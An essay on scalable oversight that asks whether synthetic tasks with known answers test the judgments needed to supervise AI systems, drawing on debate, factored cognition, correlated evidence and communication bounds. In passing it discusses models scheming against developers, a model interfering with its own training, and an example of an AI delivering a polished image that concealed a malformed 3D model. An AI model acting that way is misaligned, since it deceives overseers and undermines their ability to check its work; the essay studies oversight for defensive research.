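# Whether synthetic tasks test the judgments that scalable oversight needs

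## What the dispute is about

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways for people, or weaker AI models that people trust, to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as supervision that stays effective after models reach roughly human-level performance. The methods are hard to test because they are meant for cases where nobody can tell whether the AI's answer is right, and an experimenter who picked such a case could not score the result. Many researchers therefore try the methods out on artificial problems with known answers, such as tracing a path through a graph or counting labelled records. Others doubt that success on these problems shows much about the work that people will need to oversee.

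Suppose a city official has one hour to approve or reject a 300-page report, written by an AI system, on replacing the city's bridges. Reading the whole report at an ordinary speed would take about six hours. The official could read fifty pages and leave the rest unchecked, ask a second AI system for the report's weakest claims and read only the pages behind those, or have two copies of a model argue for and against approval and then decide between them. The last option is called debate. It is a well-known example of an oversight protocol, a fixed procedure by which a judge reaches a verdict with AI help. The judge is whoever gives the verdict, which here is the official but in many experiments is a weaker model. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) introduces the problem with nearly the same case, a big AI-written report on public policy whose readers do not understand the science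 well enough to say how the report should be improved.

The official might also split up the job. Factored cognition means solving a large problem by dividing it into small ones and giving each to a worker who sees only part of the whole. The term comes from the research non-profit Ought, whose *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to answer a question, and you may hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If every copy had 100 assistants of its own, and so on down, which questions would still be out of reach?

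For the bridge report, 100 assistants would read three pages each. Suppose page 30 lists a bridge's weight limit as 20 tonnes, and page 250 includes a plan for 26-tonne refuse lorries to cross that bridge. Neither assistant sees anything wrong, and the official learns of the conflict only if both figures reach someone who can compare them. But nobody has told the assistants to pass on these two figures out of thousands. A limit on how much each worker can read or pass on is called an information bottleneck. It can stop the group from solving the problem even when every worker does their own part perfectly.

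Suppose the group answers "approve". The official could not tell in the first place whether that is correct, and an experimenter in the same position learns only that the group reached a verdict. To find out whether the splitting worked, the experimenter needs ground truth, the answer against which to score the verdict. Most of the experiments recommended in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, likewise need a stand-in task whose ground truth somebody already knows.

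A synthetic task gets its ground truth from the rule that generates it. For example, a program can generate 5,000 library loans and compute how many readers borrowed the same book twice before any worker sees a record. When EleutherAI, an open research group, tested whether decomposition helped the language model GPT-3, it chose arithmetic partly because examples are easy to generate. Early experiments on iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a group of workers like the official's, also used artificial problems.

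A natural task uses material or work that nobody produced for the test. Ought's *A set of tasks for evaluating scalable problem solving* proposes several, from a question about a book ("Why didn't Harry kiss Sally?") to "What should I work on next?" People have to supply the ground truth for such tasks. Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, with an existing answer key, about short stories of some 5,000 words. They gave participants five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Participants did better with a chatbot's help than they or the chatbot did alone.

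A hybrid task adds planted dependencies to natural text. A planted dependency is a relation between distant passages that the experimenter inserts and that a correct answer must use. For example, the experimenter takes a real bridge report in which the lorries are within the weight limit, lowers the limit on page 30, and asks whether the lorry route is safe. The answer depends on comparing the new limit with the lorries' weights, which are given elsewhere in the report.

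### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described tasks in 2024 as lying on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, and Bowkis and colleagues adopt this idea. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as judging what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

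A task can be fuzzy and still easy to oversee. Hardly anyone could write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses without trouble. The institute's paper uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" only when human judgment is also systematically flawed. An experimenter can cancel out scattered mistakes by asking more reviewers, but not systematic mistakes, which the reviewers share. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. A poll of the best experts of 1880 would have produced a confident but wrong answer key.

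Even without shared error, a fuzzy task provides poor ground truth. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, and estimated how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's. Preferences matched 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement rose to 68% once the researchers had talked through their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only preferences held with strong confidence. It reached 77% when they also dropped pairs of proposals whose scores were less than two points apart on a five-point scale. That left 92 comparisons, on which the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the human labels 60% of the time. Both filters raise agreement by discarding less certain or closer calls, so the remaining comparisons are the least fuzzy part of the task.

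### The two positions

The case for synthetic tasks is that they make it easier to tell why workers succeed or fail. When a group of workers fails on a natural task, they may have lacked background knowledge, the question may have been ambiguous, or the answer key may have been wrong. When the group succeeds, a model may simply have remembered the book. Bowman and colleagues had to leave out one of their five participants on the story questions, who scored 89% unaided while the other four averaged 49%, because the design needed people who could not do the task alone. Invented data, such as 5,000 made-up library loans, avoids this problem because nobody has prior knowledge of it. The experimenter can also hold everything else fixed and vary, say, how many records each worker may read, so if scores collapse at some point the cause is hardly in doubt. The generating rule can also produce problems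 of any size, including ones too large for any human to solve. *Synthetic Scalable Oversight* (2026), a proposal to test protocols on simulated networks of claims, emphasizes this advantage because a protocol that works on small problems may fail on large ones, and tests limited to small problems would miss the failure. It also concedes that everything depends on making the networks realistic, which it calls the hardest part. Finally, if a protocol cannot bring two figures to the same worker when comparing them is trivial, it is hard to see why it would manage when the comparison is also a matter of opinion.

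Critics reply that oversight fails on matters of opinion. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current protocols assume that a single person can give a clear and correct judgment on each small subtask. A synthetic task makes that assumption true by construction, and so cannot test it. One of their examples of a subtask is judging how relevant a given experiment is to whether the next AI model will scheme against its developers. However finely that subtask is split, it still requires judgment. Oversight can also fail before there is a task to split. Ajeya Cotra's essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposed testing oversight on tasks where models already beat typical people but not experts. A commenter on the essay argues that a person may not understand what they want in enough detail to ask the right question, let alone evaluate the answer. For example, an official might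 check whether a city's bridges will come in under budget when the question was whether the city needs them. Michael likewise holds that what people think they want is often not what they want, and that nobody knows how to get an oversight signal for the difference. Some research experience also supports the critics. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his colleagues devoted much of their scalable oversight research in 2025 to hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they had labels do not benefit from reasoning. If so, some natural tasks with answer keys also fail to test the judgments that oversight needs.

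These positions, as stated, are compatible. The two sides disagree about transfer, the extent to which a result on one kind of task holds on another. The argument about transfer tends to go wrong because "realistic" and "hard" each refer to several properties at once.

### Three questions that the dispute runs together

Tasks differ in whether they need the whole input, whether anyone can check the answer, and whether answering takes judgment. The bridge report provides an example question for every combination. Here, "check" means settling the answer to the satisfaction of everyone competent, however much effort that takes.

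| Question about the bridge report | Needs the whole report | Someone can check the answer | Takes judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the cost table on page 40 add up? | no | yes | no |
| How many footnotes cite a source from before 2010? | yes | yes | no |
| Did 412 drivers fill in the survey on page 88, whose forms the city has shredded? | no | no | no |
| How many figures in the report differ from files that the city has since deleted? | yes | no | no |
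| Will the bridge on page 61 open by next March? | no | yes, by waiting | yes |
| Will the whole programme stay within budget? | yes | yes, by waiting | yes |
| Is the flood warning on page 12 strong enough? | no | no | yes |
| Does the report give too little weight to people who would lose their homes? | yes | no | yes |

Length is a poor guide to whether a task needs the whole input. Goldman and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, separated two things that length hides: scope, or how much necessary information there is to find, and dispersion, or how hard it is to find within the text. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, turned both into numbers. Let *L* be the length of the text, *S* the total length of the passages that hold the evidence, and *H* the distance from the start of the first such passage to the end of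 the last. Then

scope = *S* / *L*

dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

so that dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first piece of evidence and the last. Qin and colleagues count in tokens, the word fragments that models read, but pages will do. For the weight limit on page 30 and the lorries on page 250, scope is 2/300, or 0.7%, and dispersion is 219/298, or 0.73. Move the lorries to page 32 and scope stays the same while dispersion drops to 0.003, at which point a single assistant with three pages could catch the conflict.

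They add a third measure, reasoning depth, which is the number of operations in the longest chain where each depends on the one before. Checking the lorry's weight against the limit has depth two, because the two lookups can happen at the same time and only the comparison depends on them. Counting the old footnotes also has depth two, however many there are, while tracing a path through a graph gets deeper with every step. Counting and path tracing, the two stock examples of synthetic tasks, are therefore hard for a group of workers in different ways.

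Qin and colleagues applied the measures to 6,550 questions about long natural texts, favoring questions that require combining evidence. The median question needed 0.66% of its text, or about two pages of a 300-page report. As texts got longer, the models' scores fell sharply when the evidence was widely dispersed but stayed fairly stable when it was close together. The median may be low partly because of how they chose the questions. Where a source did not mark its evidence, they kept a question only if a model could answer it from retrieved passages alone, which would tend to exclude questions about a text as a whole. Still, an experimenter who picks a natural task because the document is very long may end up with one that hardly tests combining information.

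In *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, Cleo Nardo (2026) objects to treating "hard to verify" as a single category, and a reader's comment on the post singles out tasks that are merely expensive to verify. The footnote count is one of these, since someone has to go through the whole report, but only once, before the experiment starts. The question about the shredded survey forms is as plainly factual as any in the table, but no budget could recover the forms needed to check it.

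People most often confuse needing judgment with lacking a checkable answer, because the two usually occur together. A forecast can need judgment and still be checkable. Predicting whether a bridge will open on time, for example, takes a feel for contractors, weather and local politics, but the prediction can be checked on the planned opening date. The experimenter can avoid the wait by using an old report on a bridge whose outcome is already known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing the same for research, using finished projects too recent to be in the model's training data. The model then has to use judgment, while the experimenter already knows how the projects turned out. Such an experiment needs many projects, because a sound forecast can turn out wrong through bad luck.

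Defenders of synthetic tasks usually have in mind something like the footnote question, while critics are thinking of something like the question about people's homes. These questions differ both in whether anyone can check the answer and in whether answering takes judgment. If a protocol did well on the footnotes and badly on the homes, nobody could tell from the scores whether the workers had judged badly or the answer key recorded only one side's opinion. Comparing the footnote question with the budget question is more useful because they differ only in that the budget question takes judgment.

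## Naming the judgments the overseer must make

An experimenter has to name the judgment to be tested before building a task around it, because the budget question involves more than one. Someone forecasting whether a bridge programme will stay within budget has to find out what earlier bridges cost and decide how closely they resemble the new ones. The forecaster should also notice if three reassuring estimates all rest on one traffic survey. A protocol might help a lot with finding the earlier costs but not at all with noticing that the estimates share a source.

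*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification and illustrates it with a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. An AI trained to imitate planners would copy verdicts that may be far from the best, and an AI trained on how transit systems turn out would wait ten years for each new result. Instead, a person splits the question into parts and asks copies of the AI which design is more useful, which costs less overall, and what could go wrong with each. These questions can be split again. The usefulness of a design, for example, depends on which passengers it serves badly, how many people will ride, and how often the system will be out of service.

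At least six judgments go into the comparison.

| Judgment | Where the transit comparison needs it |
|---|---|
| Finding relevant facts | Looking up what similar lines in other cities cost to build |
| Choosing how to split the question | Dividing it into usefulness, cost and risk, and not, say, district by district |
| Judging relevance | Deciding how far another city's costs are a guide to this city's |
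| Trading off values | Deciding how much slower one district's journeys may get so that others get faster |
| Combining correlated evidence | Weighing three favourable forecasts that all use the same passenger count |
| Noticing that the question is badly posed | Realising that more buses might serve the city better than either design |

The first four judgments fit obviously into the breakdown in the paper's appendix. The other two are easy to miss because they don't belong to any branch. The shared passenger count connects branches, and the case for buses is outside all of them.

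### Which of the six a generated task can test

Finding facts is the part of the overseer's work that synthetic tasks can reproduce most closely. A program can hide the cost of a similar line among thousands of invented records and check whether a worker found it.

Synthetic tasks only partly test the judgment of how to split a problem. Christiano and colleagues ran their experiments on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, and a hand-written algorithm rather than a person chose every split. They say these experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. An experimenter could make the workers find their own split, but the rule that generated the problem would still guarantee that a good one exists. There is no such guarantee for the transit system. If the more expensive design needs higher fares, fewer people will ride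 it, so the team working on cost has information that the team working on usefulness needs. Whether the line can be extended later affects usefulness, cost and risk, but none of the branches spelled out in the appendix covers it.

Christiano and colleagues defend splitting even when it is wasteful, so long as it helps at all, because ten copies that do even 10% better than one already provide something to learn from. This standard suits training, where small gains add up over many rounds, but it is less reassuring to an official who has one decision to make.

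The simplest generated test of relevance labels each record relevant or irrelevant and measures whether workers ignore the irrelevant ones. In the transit comparison, though, relevance is a matter of degree. A program could also generate degrees of relevance by inventing cities whose building costs depend on soil and wages by a fixed formula. A worker who has seen enough of these cities can estimate how well one city's costs predict another's, but this mostly tests learning from examples. A planner with only two comparable projects has to rely on knowing why tunnels cost what they do, and that knowledge doesn't help in a city whose costs follow an arbitrary formula.

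Synthetic tasks have no counterpart to the choice of how to trade off values. Suppose design A costs 500 million to build and 10 million a year to maintain, design B costs 300 million to build and 20 million a year to maintain, and both last 40 years. If the planners discount future costs at 3% a year, A is cheaper by about 31 million. At 5%, B is cheaper by about 28 million. A worker can look up the interest rate at which the city borrows, but the appendix also lists "our intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much the city cares about later years for their own sake, and no record contains that. If an experimenter dictates a rate, the rest is arithmetic, and the task tests only whether every worker far down the tree receives the rate and uses it. That is still worth testing, because a group that ignores its judge's stated values is no use for oversight.

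Christiano and colleagues also write that if there were an external measure of which transit system is better, nobody would need a person to propose a breakdown, because an AI could search for whatever predicted that measure best. Without such a measure, the breakdown can define the task, because the person who decides what to compare and how to add it up is partly deciding what counts as the right answer. A synthetic task cannot reproduce that situation because its answer exists before anyone breaks the task down.

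A program can easily generate badly posed questions if "badly posed" means unanswerable. For example, it can ask for the quickest route between two stations that no line connects, and check whether anyone objects. The transit question has a different fault, which is that the city would be making a mistake by acting on even a good answer to it. An experimenter can imitate this fault by writing the purpose into the task. The task could state that the city wants the shortest average journey for a fixed sum, offer two designs, and include background material describing a bus network that beats both, so that the right answer is "neither". This works because a program can score answers against the stated purpose, but people often discover their purpose only after they see the result.

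Natural tasks do not necessarily fill the gap. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work and found the tasks well-defined and relatively self-contained, so somebody had already decided what the question was. AI systems may be weaker at choosing the question. In a study described in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), 936 AI agents wrote research papers for 12 weeks, choosing their own hypotheses within broad themes that people set. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' work scored higher on rigour and lower on novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, against 20% of the agents' papers. This evidence is limited because language models supplied at least some of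 the ratings, and because choosing a worthwhile question is not quite the same skill as spotting a bad one.

### Subtasks that stay fuzzy

Bowkis and colleagues argue that decomposing a task into smaller pieces is likely to leave some difficult judgments on which experts disagree. The experiment in their example subtask uses a model organism, a model that researchers have made misbehave so that they can study it. Someone has to decide how far a result from that model applies to a different one. A wrong decision can invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

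The transit tree ends in the same way. One branch goes from usefulness to groups of passengers, and from each group to what matters most to that group. A worker at the end of that branch has to decide whether night-shift cleaners care more about the fare or about the bus turning up. This is much easier than deciding which transit system is better, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a question is useful whenever each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They regard how often this holds for alignment research as an open question.

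Splitting a question can fail even when every piece looks easy. Suppose all the workers drive to work and underrate how much a missed bus matters. If the question is split across forty groups of passengers, the workers make the same mistake forty times, and their agreement looks like confirmation. An experimenter who wants to know whether splitting helps should therefore score the pieces as well as the final verdict, and check whether the mistakes tend to be in the same direction. This requires pieces with known answers, which are easy to create for a synthetic task but hard to get for a natural one.

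Their other objection concerns combining judgments about the parts of a question into a conclusion. In debate, as first proposed, the debaters break a claim into a deductive argument. If every step holds, so does the conclusion, and the judge need only examine the step in dispute. An overall safety assessment, their term for an estimate of how likely it is that the next model is not scheming, instead combines probabilities, and the result can be badly wrong even if each probability is right.

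### Ten favourable papers

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. The papers have something in common that the reader doesn't know about, perhaps that they all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. The example includes no figures, but they are easy to add.

Suppose each paper comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is not. One favourable paper then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If the papers are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by

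3¹⁰ = 59,049

so a reader who started at even odds would now put the odds of safety at 59,049 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers share a flaw which makes all ten favourable whether or not the model is safe. Then

P(ten favourable, if safe) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.414

P(ten favourable, if unsafe) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.100

and the odds are only about 4 to 1. The chance that the model is unsafe has gone from 1 in 59,050 to roughly 1 in 5. Taken singly, the papers have hardly changed, since one favourable result still multiplies the odds by about 2.5. Nearly all the damage is in the combination.

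The result depends heavily on the chance of a shared flaw, and none of the papers contains that number. If the chance is 1%, the odds are about 35 to 1. Even if it is 0.1%, they are about 347 to 1, which is still 170 times weaker than the independent figure.

More favourable papers do not help, either. With a 10% chance of the flaw, four favourable papers out of four give odds of 6.4 to 1, ten out of ten give 4.1 to 1, and twenty out of twenty give 2.1 to 1. A safe model should produce an unfavourable paper now and then, so a long run of favourable ones makes the flaw more likely. One unfavourable paper is reassuring because the flaw would have prevented it. Nine favourable papers and one unfavourable give odds of about 2,800 to 1.

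A synthetic task can test this fairly well. The experimenter generates batches of results with a known chance of a shared flaw, gives each paper to a different worker, and asks the group how likely the model is to be safe. The experimenter can calculate the correct odds. Someone who treats the papers as independent will find ten out of ten more reassuring than nine out of ten, while someone who allows for the flaw will find ten out of ten far less reassuring than nine. Because the two methods produce different rankings of the batches as well as different odds, the experimenter can see which one the group used.

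The test also involves an information bottleneck. The worker who reads one paper must pass on what the paper assumes as well as what it found. "Favourable, and well conducted" may be an accurate summary, but it leaves out the assumptions, which the combiner needs.

Bowkis and colleagues mention two complications that a program could also generate. First, the errors in several papers can be related even when no two papers' errors are. For instance, suppose separate coin tosses decide whether each of the first two papers is wrong, and the third is wrong exactly when one of the first two is wrong and the other is right. Any two of these papers look unrelated, but together they determine the third, so workers who compare papers two at a time will never detect the dependence. Second, the pattern can change without warning. If the next model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper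 that had ruled this out fails at once. A generator can switch patterns after the workers have got used to the old one.

The 10% figure would be hard to obtain for real safety assessments. In the experiment, the workers either receive it or estimate it from earlier batches whose outcomes they can see. Nobody has a stock of earlier safety assessments that turned out right or wrong in known proportions, and the shared flaw may be an assumption that no one has thought to write down. The synthetic task can therefore show whether a group handles a suspicion correctly once somebody has it, but not whether anybody would have had it in the first place, which is probably more important for safety.

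Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring how well AI agents predict datasets of correlated events, which would partly test the judgment an overseer needs. An experimenter could take old records of ten bridges built by one contractor and ask an agent for the chance that all ten opened late. The records show whether they did, and the agent has to notice without prompting that the bridges share a contractor.

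Two ways around the problem still require the other judgments. An AI could pick out a few key papers to leave less to combine, but then, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, everything depends on its judgment of which papers matter. Or an opponent in a debate could argue that all ten papers share a doubtful assumption. This seems to me the most promising use of the existing protocols, but the judge must still decide how doubtful the assumption is, and splitting the question further won't settle that.

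### Whether a judgment can be tested on its own

All of this assumes that an experimenter can isolate one judgment and study it. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of Bowkis's, doubts this. Commenting on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* in 2026, Pfau argued that fuzzy judgment runs through all of research and is not confined to a part that someone could audit separately. A model that writes a new codebase makes dozens of such calls, such as how to lay out the code so that others can read it, what to plot, and which patterns look interesting enough to mention. Checking them all would be impractical. Pfau added that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model, or a few closely related ones, would lose this protection.

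Leike replied that there are many fuzzy calls but that most of them arguably do not matter much. He agreed that correlated error is a worry, and he expects that people will still evaluate the important results for a period, which would let them notice such errors and prompt the models to avoid them. The post itself says that taste-based decisions take up only a very small fraction of the time his colleagues spend on alignment research. It suggests that models lacking taste could try many ideas, filter the findings and replicate the most interesting ones several times.

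Time spent is a weak measure of importance, since choosing which experiment to run may take a minute and determine a month's work. Leike's stronger argument is that small judgment calls are individually harmless, but whether that is enough depends on Pfau's other point. Suppose a project contains 100 such calls, each shifting the result by one unit. The shifts typically add up to about 10 units if their directions are random, but to 100 if they all go the same way. Replicating the project with the same model would not show which of these happened, because the model may well make the same calls again.

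An experimenter could get some evidence on this by taking a finished project, asking several people and several copies of one model to make its small decisions again, and recording how often the conclusion changes and in which direction. If Leike is right, the conclusion will rarely change, whereas if Pfau is right, the copies' conclusions will shift in the same direction and the people's will not.

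In a test of a single judgment, the judge already knows where judgment is needed. A judge who rates the relevance of an experiment well when asked to may still miss the same issue on page 140 of a report.

### When automatic scores and experts disagree

If ordinary work requires judgment throughout, an automatic score that covers only the checkable part should be higher than an expert's rating of the whole. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, compares the two directly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task and had written tests for the finished code. METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt the tasks without seeing those tests. The agent's code passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

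METR's staff then read 15 of the submissions and found none that the project could accept as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core of the task wrong. METR estimated that the passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average. Faults outside the core function were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed, which suggests that the score carried little information about them, though four passing cases are too few to be sure.

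This is weaker evidence for the critics of synthetic tasks than it looks. A program can catch most formatting problems, so part of the gap comes from things the tests could have covered but did not. Problems with documentation and readability are closer to what the critics have in mind. The evidence is also weaker because the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers, both projects have unusually high standards, and the model is old.

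Newer models have not closed the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and graded the results by hand. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The two best models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the hand grading, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings, which is a failure to judge relevance. Epoch set both the tasks and the standard, so another employer might rank the models differently, but the index is still a poor guide to at least one kind of real work.

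An automated judge could in principle replace the expert, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) describes a judge for freelance projects that opens the files in real applications and inspects them as a client would, yet the paper still concludes that human judges remain necessary. It includes an example of what a judge has to catch. Asked for a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude, malformed 3D model that the picture did not show.

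The best case for automatic grading comes from investment banking. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI grader agreed with human reviewers 88.2% of the time, slightly more than the 84.6% agreement between two humans. The grader used checklists written by bankers, with an average of 150 criteria per task. The 172 bankers who designed the 100 tasks logged more than 5,700 hours, or about 57 hours for each task, which takes a banker five hours to complete. The grader did not have to decide what mattered because the bankers had already done so. An overseer who receives a new kind of report from an AI has no such checklist, and writing one would require the judgment that the experiment is supposed to examine.

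### Ought's list of tasks

Ought faced the same choice early on, when it drew up criteria for tasks that would show whether factored cognition can scale. Each task should exercise at least one capability that the group will need. Ought listed five:

- using outside knowledge that is too large for any one worker
- reasoning step by step about things that people usually judge as a whole
- working with concepts that no worker has time to learn
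- interacting with the outside world
- reasoning about which way of thinking to use

Success on all the tasks should make it likely that the group could solve much harder problems with a larger budget of workers, although Ought did not expect certainty, since some kinds of failure may appear only at very large budgets. The answers should also get visibly better or worse as the budget changes, because a question can't test the method if one worker can settle it or if no number of workers can.

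Most of the tasks that Ought proposed are natural. They include answering questions about books, answering "What should I work on next?", checking whether a proposition is true, and choosing an Airbnb. The exception is a set of exercises from an early chapter of a logic textbook, such as showing that no grammatical formula has exactly six symbols. For the Airbnb and the to-do list, the group can ask the requester a limited number of questions, and might discover that the guest would be better off staying with a friend. The guest can also say afterwards whether the flat was a good choice, which gives the experimenter an unusual kind of ground truth for a trade-off between values. None of the five capabilities covers pieces of evidence that share a hidden flaw.

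Ought also wanted tasks to have no unnecessary complexity, a criterion that fits awkwardly with these examples. If a simpler task tests the same properties with fewer workers, the experimenter should use it. This favors artificial problems for testing whether workers can together handle more material than one of them can hold, since a large graph requires that without any background knowledge. But simplifying the Airbnb task soon removes what it is meant to test, which is judging what a particular guest wants.

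## Building a task that isolates a limit on information flow

Suppose a library has 1,024 loan records, and no worker can read more than 32 of them. Every record has an ID, and some are labeled "overdue". To count the overdue loans, each of 32 workers reads 32 records and reports how many are overdue, and a manager adds up the reports. Nobody reads a record twice. Each report is a number from 0 to 32, so it takes six bits.

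Finding out whether any two records share an ID is much harder. A worker who happens to have both records will notice the match, but if the experimenter deals out the records at random, the two end up with the same worker only 3% of the time. To be sure of finding a match, the group has to put every pair of records in front of some worker. It can do this by dividing the records into 64 blocks of 16 and giving a worker two blocks at a time. If a call means one worker reading one batch, covering every pair of blocks takes

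64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 calls

which is 63 times as many as the count took, for the same records and the same workers.

The main technical advantage of a synthetic task is that an experimenter can calculate this before running any model. If a group has only 32 calls and misses the match, the experimenter can explain the failure from the arithmetic.

### Why structure matters more than length

Some arrangements need fewer calls than blocks. The 1,024 records form 523,776 pairs, and a worker with 32 records sees 496 of them, so any arrangement needs at least 523,776 / 496 = 1,056 calls. *Assignment Problems of Different-Sized Inputs in MapReduce* (Afrati, Dolev and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this bound for MapReduce, a system for splitting large computations between machines, and describes a method that reaches the bound when the number of records a worker can read is prime.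 For example, nine records can be placed in a three-by-three grid for workers who read three each. The three rows, three columns and six diagonals (which wrap round at the edges) make 12 groups, and every pair of records appears in exactly one of them. A similar arrangement of 1,056 groups exists for 32, which is not prime but is a power of a prime.

Blocks are easier to program, and people already use them with language models. *Implementing Semantic Join Operators Efficiently* (2025) matches records from two tables by making one model call for each pair of batches. The model has to end its list of matches with "Finished" so that the program can tell when an answer is incomplete.

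Neither arrangement is necessary if someone can first route the records by ID. A program could divide each ID by 64 and sort the records into bins by the remainder. Records with the same ID always land in the same bin, and a bin holds 16 records on average. If the IDs are well mixed, there is less than a 1% chance that any bin has more than 32 records, so 64 calls are nearly always enough. If only the workers can read the IDs, the sorting takes another 32 calls.

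Routing works because the ID determines where a match would have to be. No such key exists for checking whether any two records contradict each other, unless contradictions follow a pattern known in advance. Afrati and colleagues write that every pair has to be brought together for comparison when the similarity measure is too complex for shortcuts. One of their examples is a search through 6,500 drugs, or about 21 million pairs, for combinations with particular side effects.

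Some comparisons are in between. Suppose 1,024 people apply for a parking permit by answering ten yes-or-no questions, no two give the same ten answers, and the group must find out whether any two applicants who differ in a single answer got opposite decisions. The group can sort the applicants by their first five answers, which gives 32 batches of 32, and then sort them again by their last five, for a total of 64 calls. Two applicants who differ in one answer must have given the same first five or the same last five, so some worker sees them together.

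Afrati, Das Sarma and colleagues (2012), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Cost of a Map-Reduce Computation*, show that no arrangement can do better, and their method works for many other questions. Let *I* be the number of records, *O* the number of combinations of records that the answer depends on, and *g(q)* the largest number of those combinations that a worker with *q* records can check. Then the average number of workers who must read each record is at least

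*q* × *O* / (*g(q)* × *I*)

In the shared-ID task without routing, workers must cover 523,776 pairs of records (*O*), and one worker reading 32 records can cover at most 496 pairs (*g*(32)), so workers must read each record 33 times. In the permit task, only 5,120 pairs of applicants differ in a single answer, and one worker can cover at most 80 of them, so reading each record twice is enough.

Following a chain of references is hard for a different reason: each lookup depends on the result of the one before. Suppose each record names another record, and the question is where a chain of ten such references ends. All 32 workers look for the current record, and the one who has it reports the next, so the group needs ten rounds. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) proves that extra workers cannot shorten this process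 in the worst case.

| Question about 1,024 records | Calls | Times workers read each record |
|---|---|---|
| How many are overdue? | 32 | 1 |
| Do any two share an ID, if a program can sort by ID? | 64 | 1 |
| Did any two applicants who differ in one answer get opposite decisions? | 64 | 2 |
| Where does a chain of ten references end? | 320, in ten rounds | 10 |
| Do any two conflict in a way that nobody can sort for? | 1,056 | 33 |

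The input is the same length in every row, so the whole difference comes from the structure of the question. That structure also determines how the number of calls grows with the input. Doubling the number of records would double the calls needed for the count but roughly quadruple those needed for the conflicts.

The manager can become a bottleneck too. With 32,768 records, the manager would have 1,024 counts to add up, and one who can read only 32 items would need 32 assistants to add them in batches first. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues point out that many existing systems have a single manager and so merely move the bottleneck to that manager. They suggest a cascade in which workers combine their results in stages.

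### What short messages cannot carry

The workers might avoid this rereading by keeping their own records and sending each other notes. Communication complexity is the branch of computer science that studies how long such notes must be. Its best-known problem, set disjointness, is the simplest form of the question about shared IDs. Two people each have a set of items drawn from *n* possible items and must decide whether the sets overlap.

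Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that the length of their messages must grow in proportion to *n*. Roughgarden writes this as Ω(*n*) in his lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015). The result holds even if the two people take turns as often as they like, make random choices and accept a small chance of error.

With real IDs, there are usually far more possible items than any one person holds. *On the communication complexity of sparse set disjointness and exists-equal problems* (2013) covers this case, where each person has at most *k* items. The messages must grow in proportion to *k*. Håstad and Wigderson found a procedure that achieves this in about log *k* rounds, but a single round needs messages that grow as *k* log *k*.

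Someone with 512 records needs 10 bits to report how many are overdue, and someone with 1,024 needs only one bit more. But two people trying to find a shared ID need messages about twice as long when they have 1,024 records each as when they have 512 each.

This also limits what the 32 workers can do. If 16 of them are on each side of a room, the total length of the messages that cross the room must grow in proportion to the number of records on each side, which is 512 here. A protocol that limits each worker to a one-line summary, however large the batch, will therefore fail once the batches are large enough, even with more intelligent workers. The limit also applies to routing, which moves the records themselves.

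The theorem leaves out the constant of proportionality, so an experimenter cannot use it to determine whether a batch of 32 is already too large for a one-line summary. It also concerns the worst case, in which the sets overlap in one item or none. If a tenth of the IDs had duplicates, the workers could probably find one by comparing small samples.

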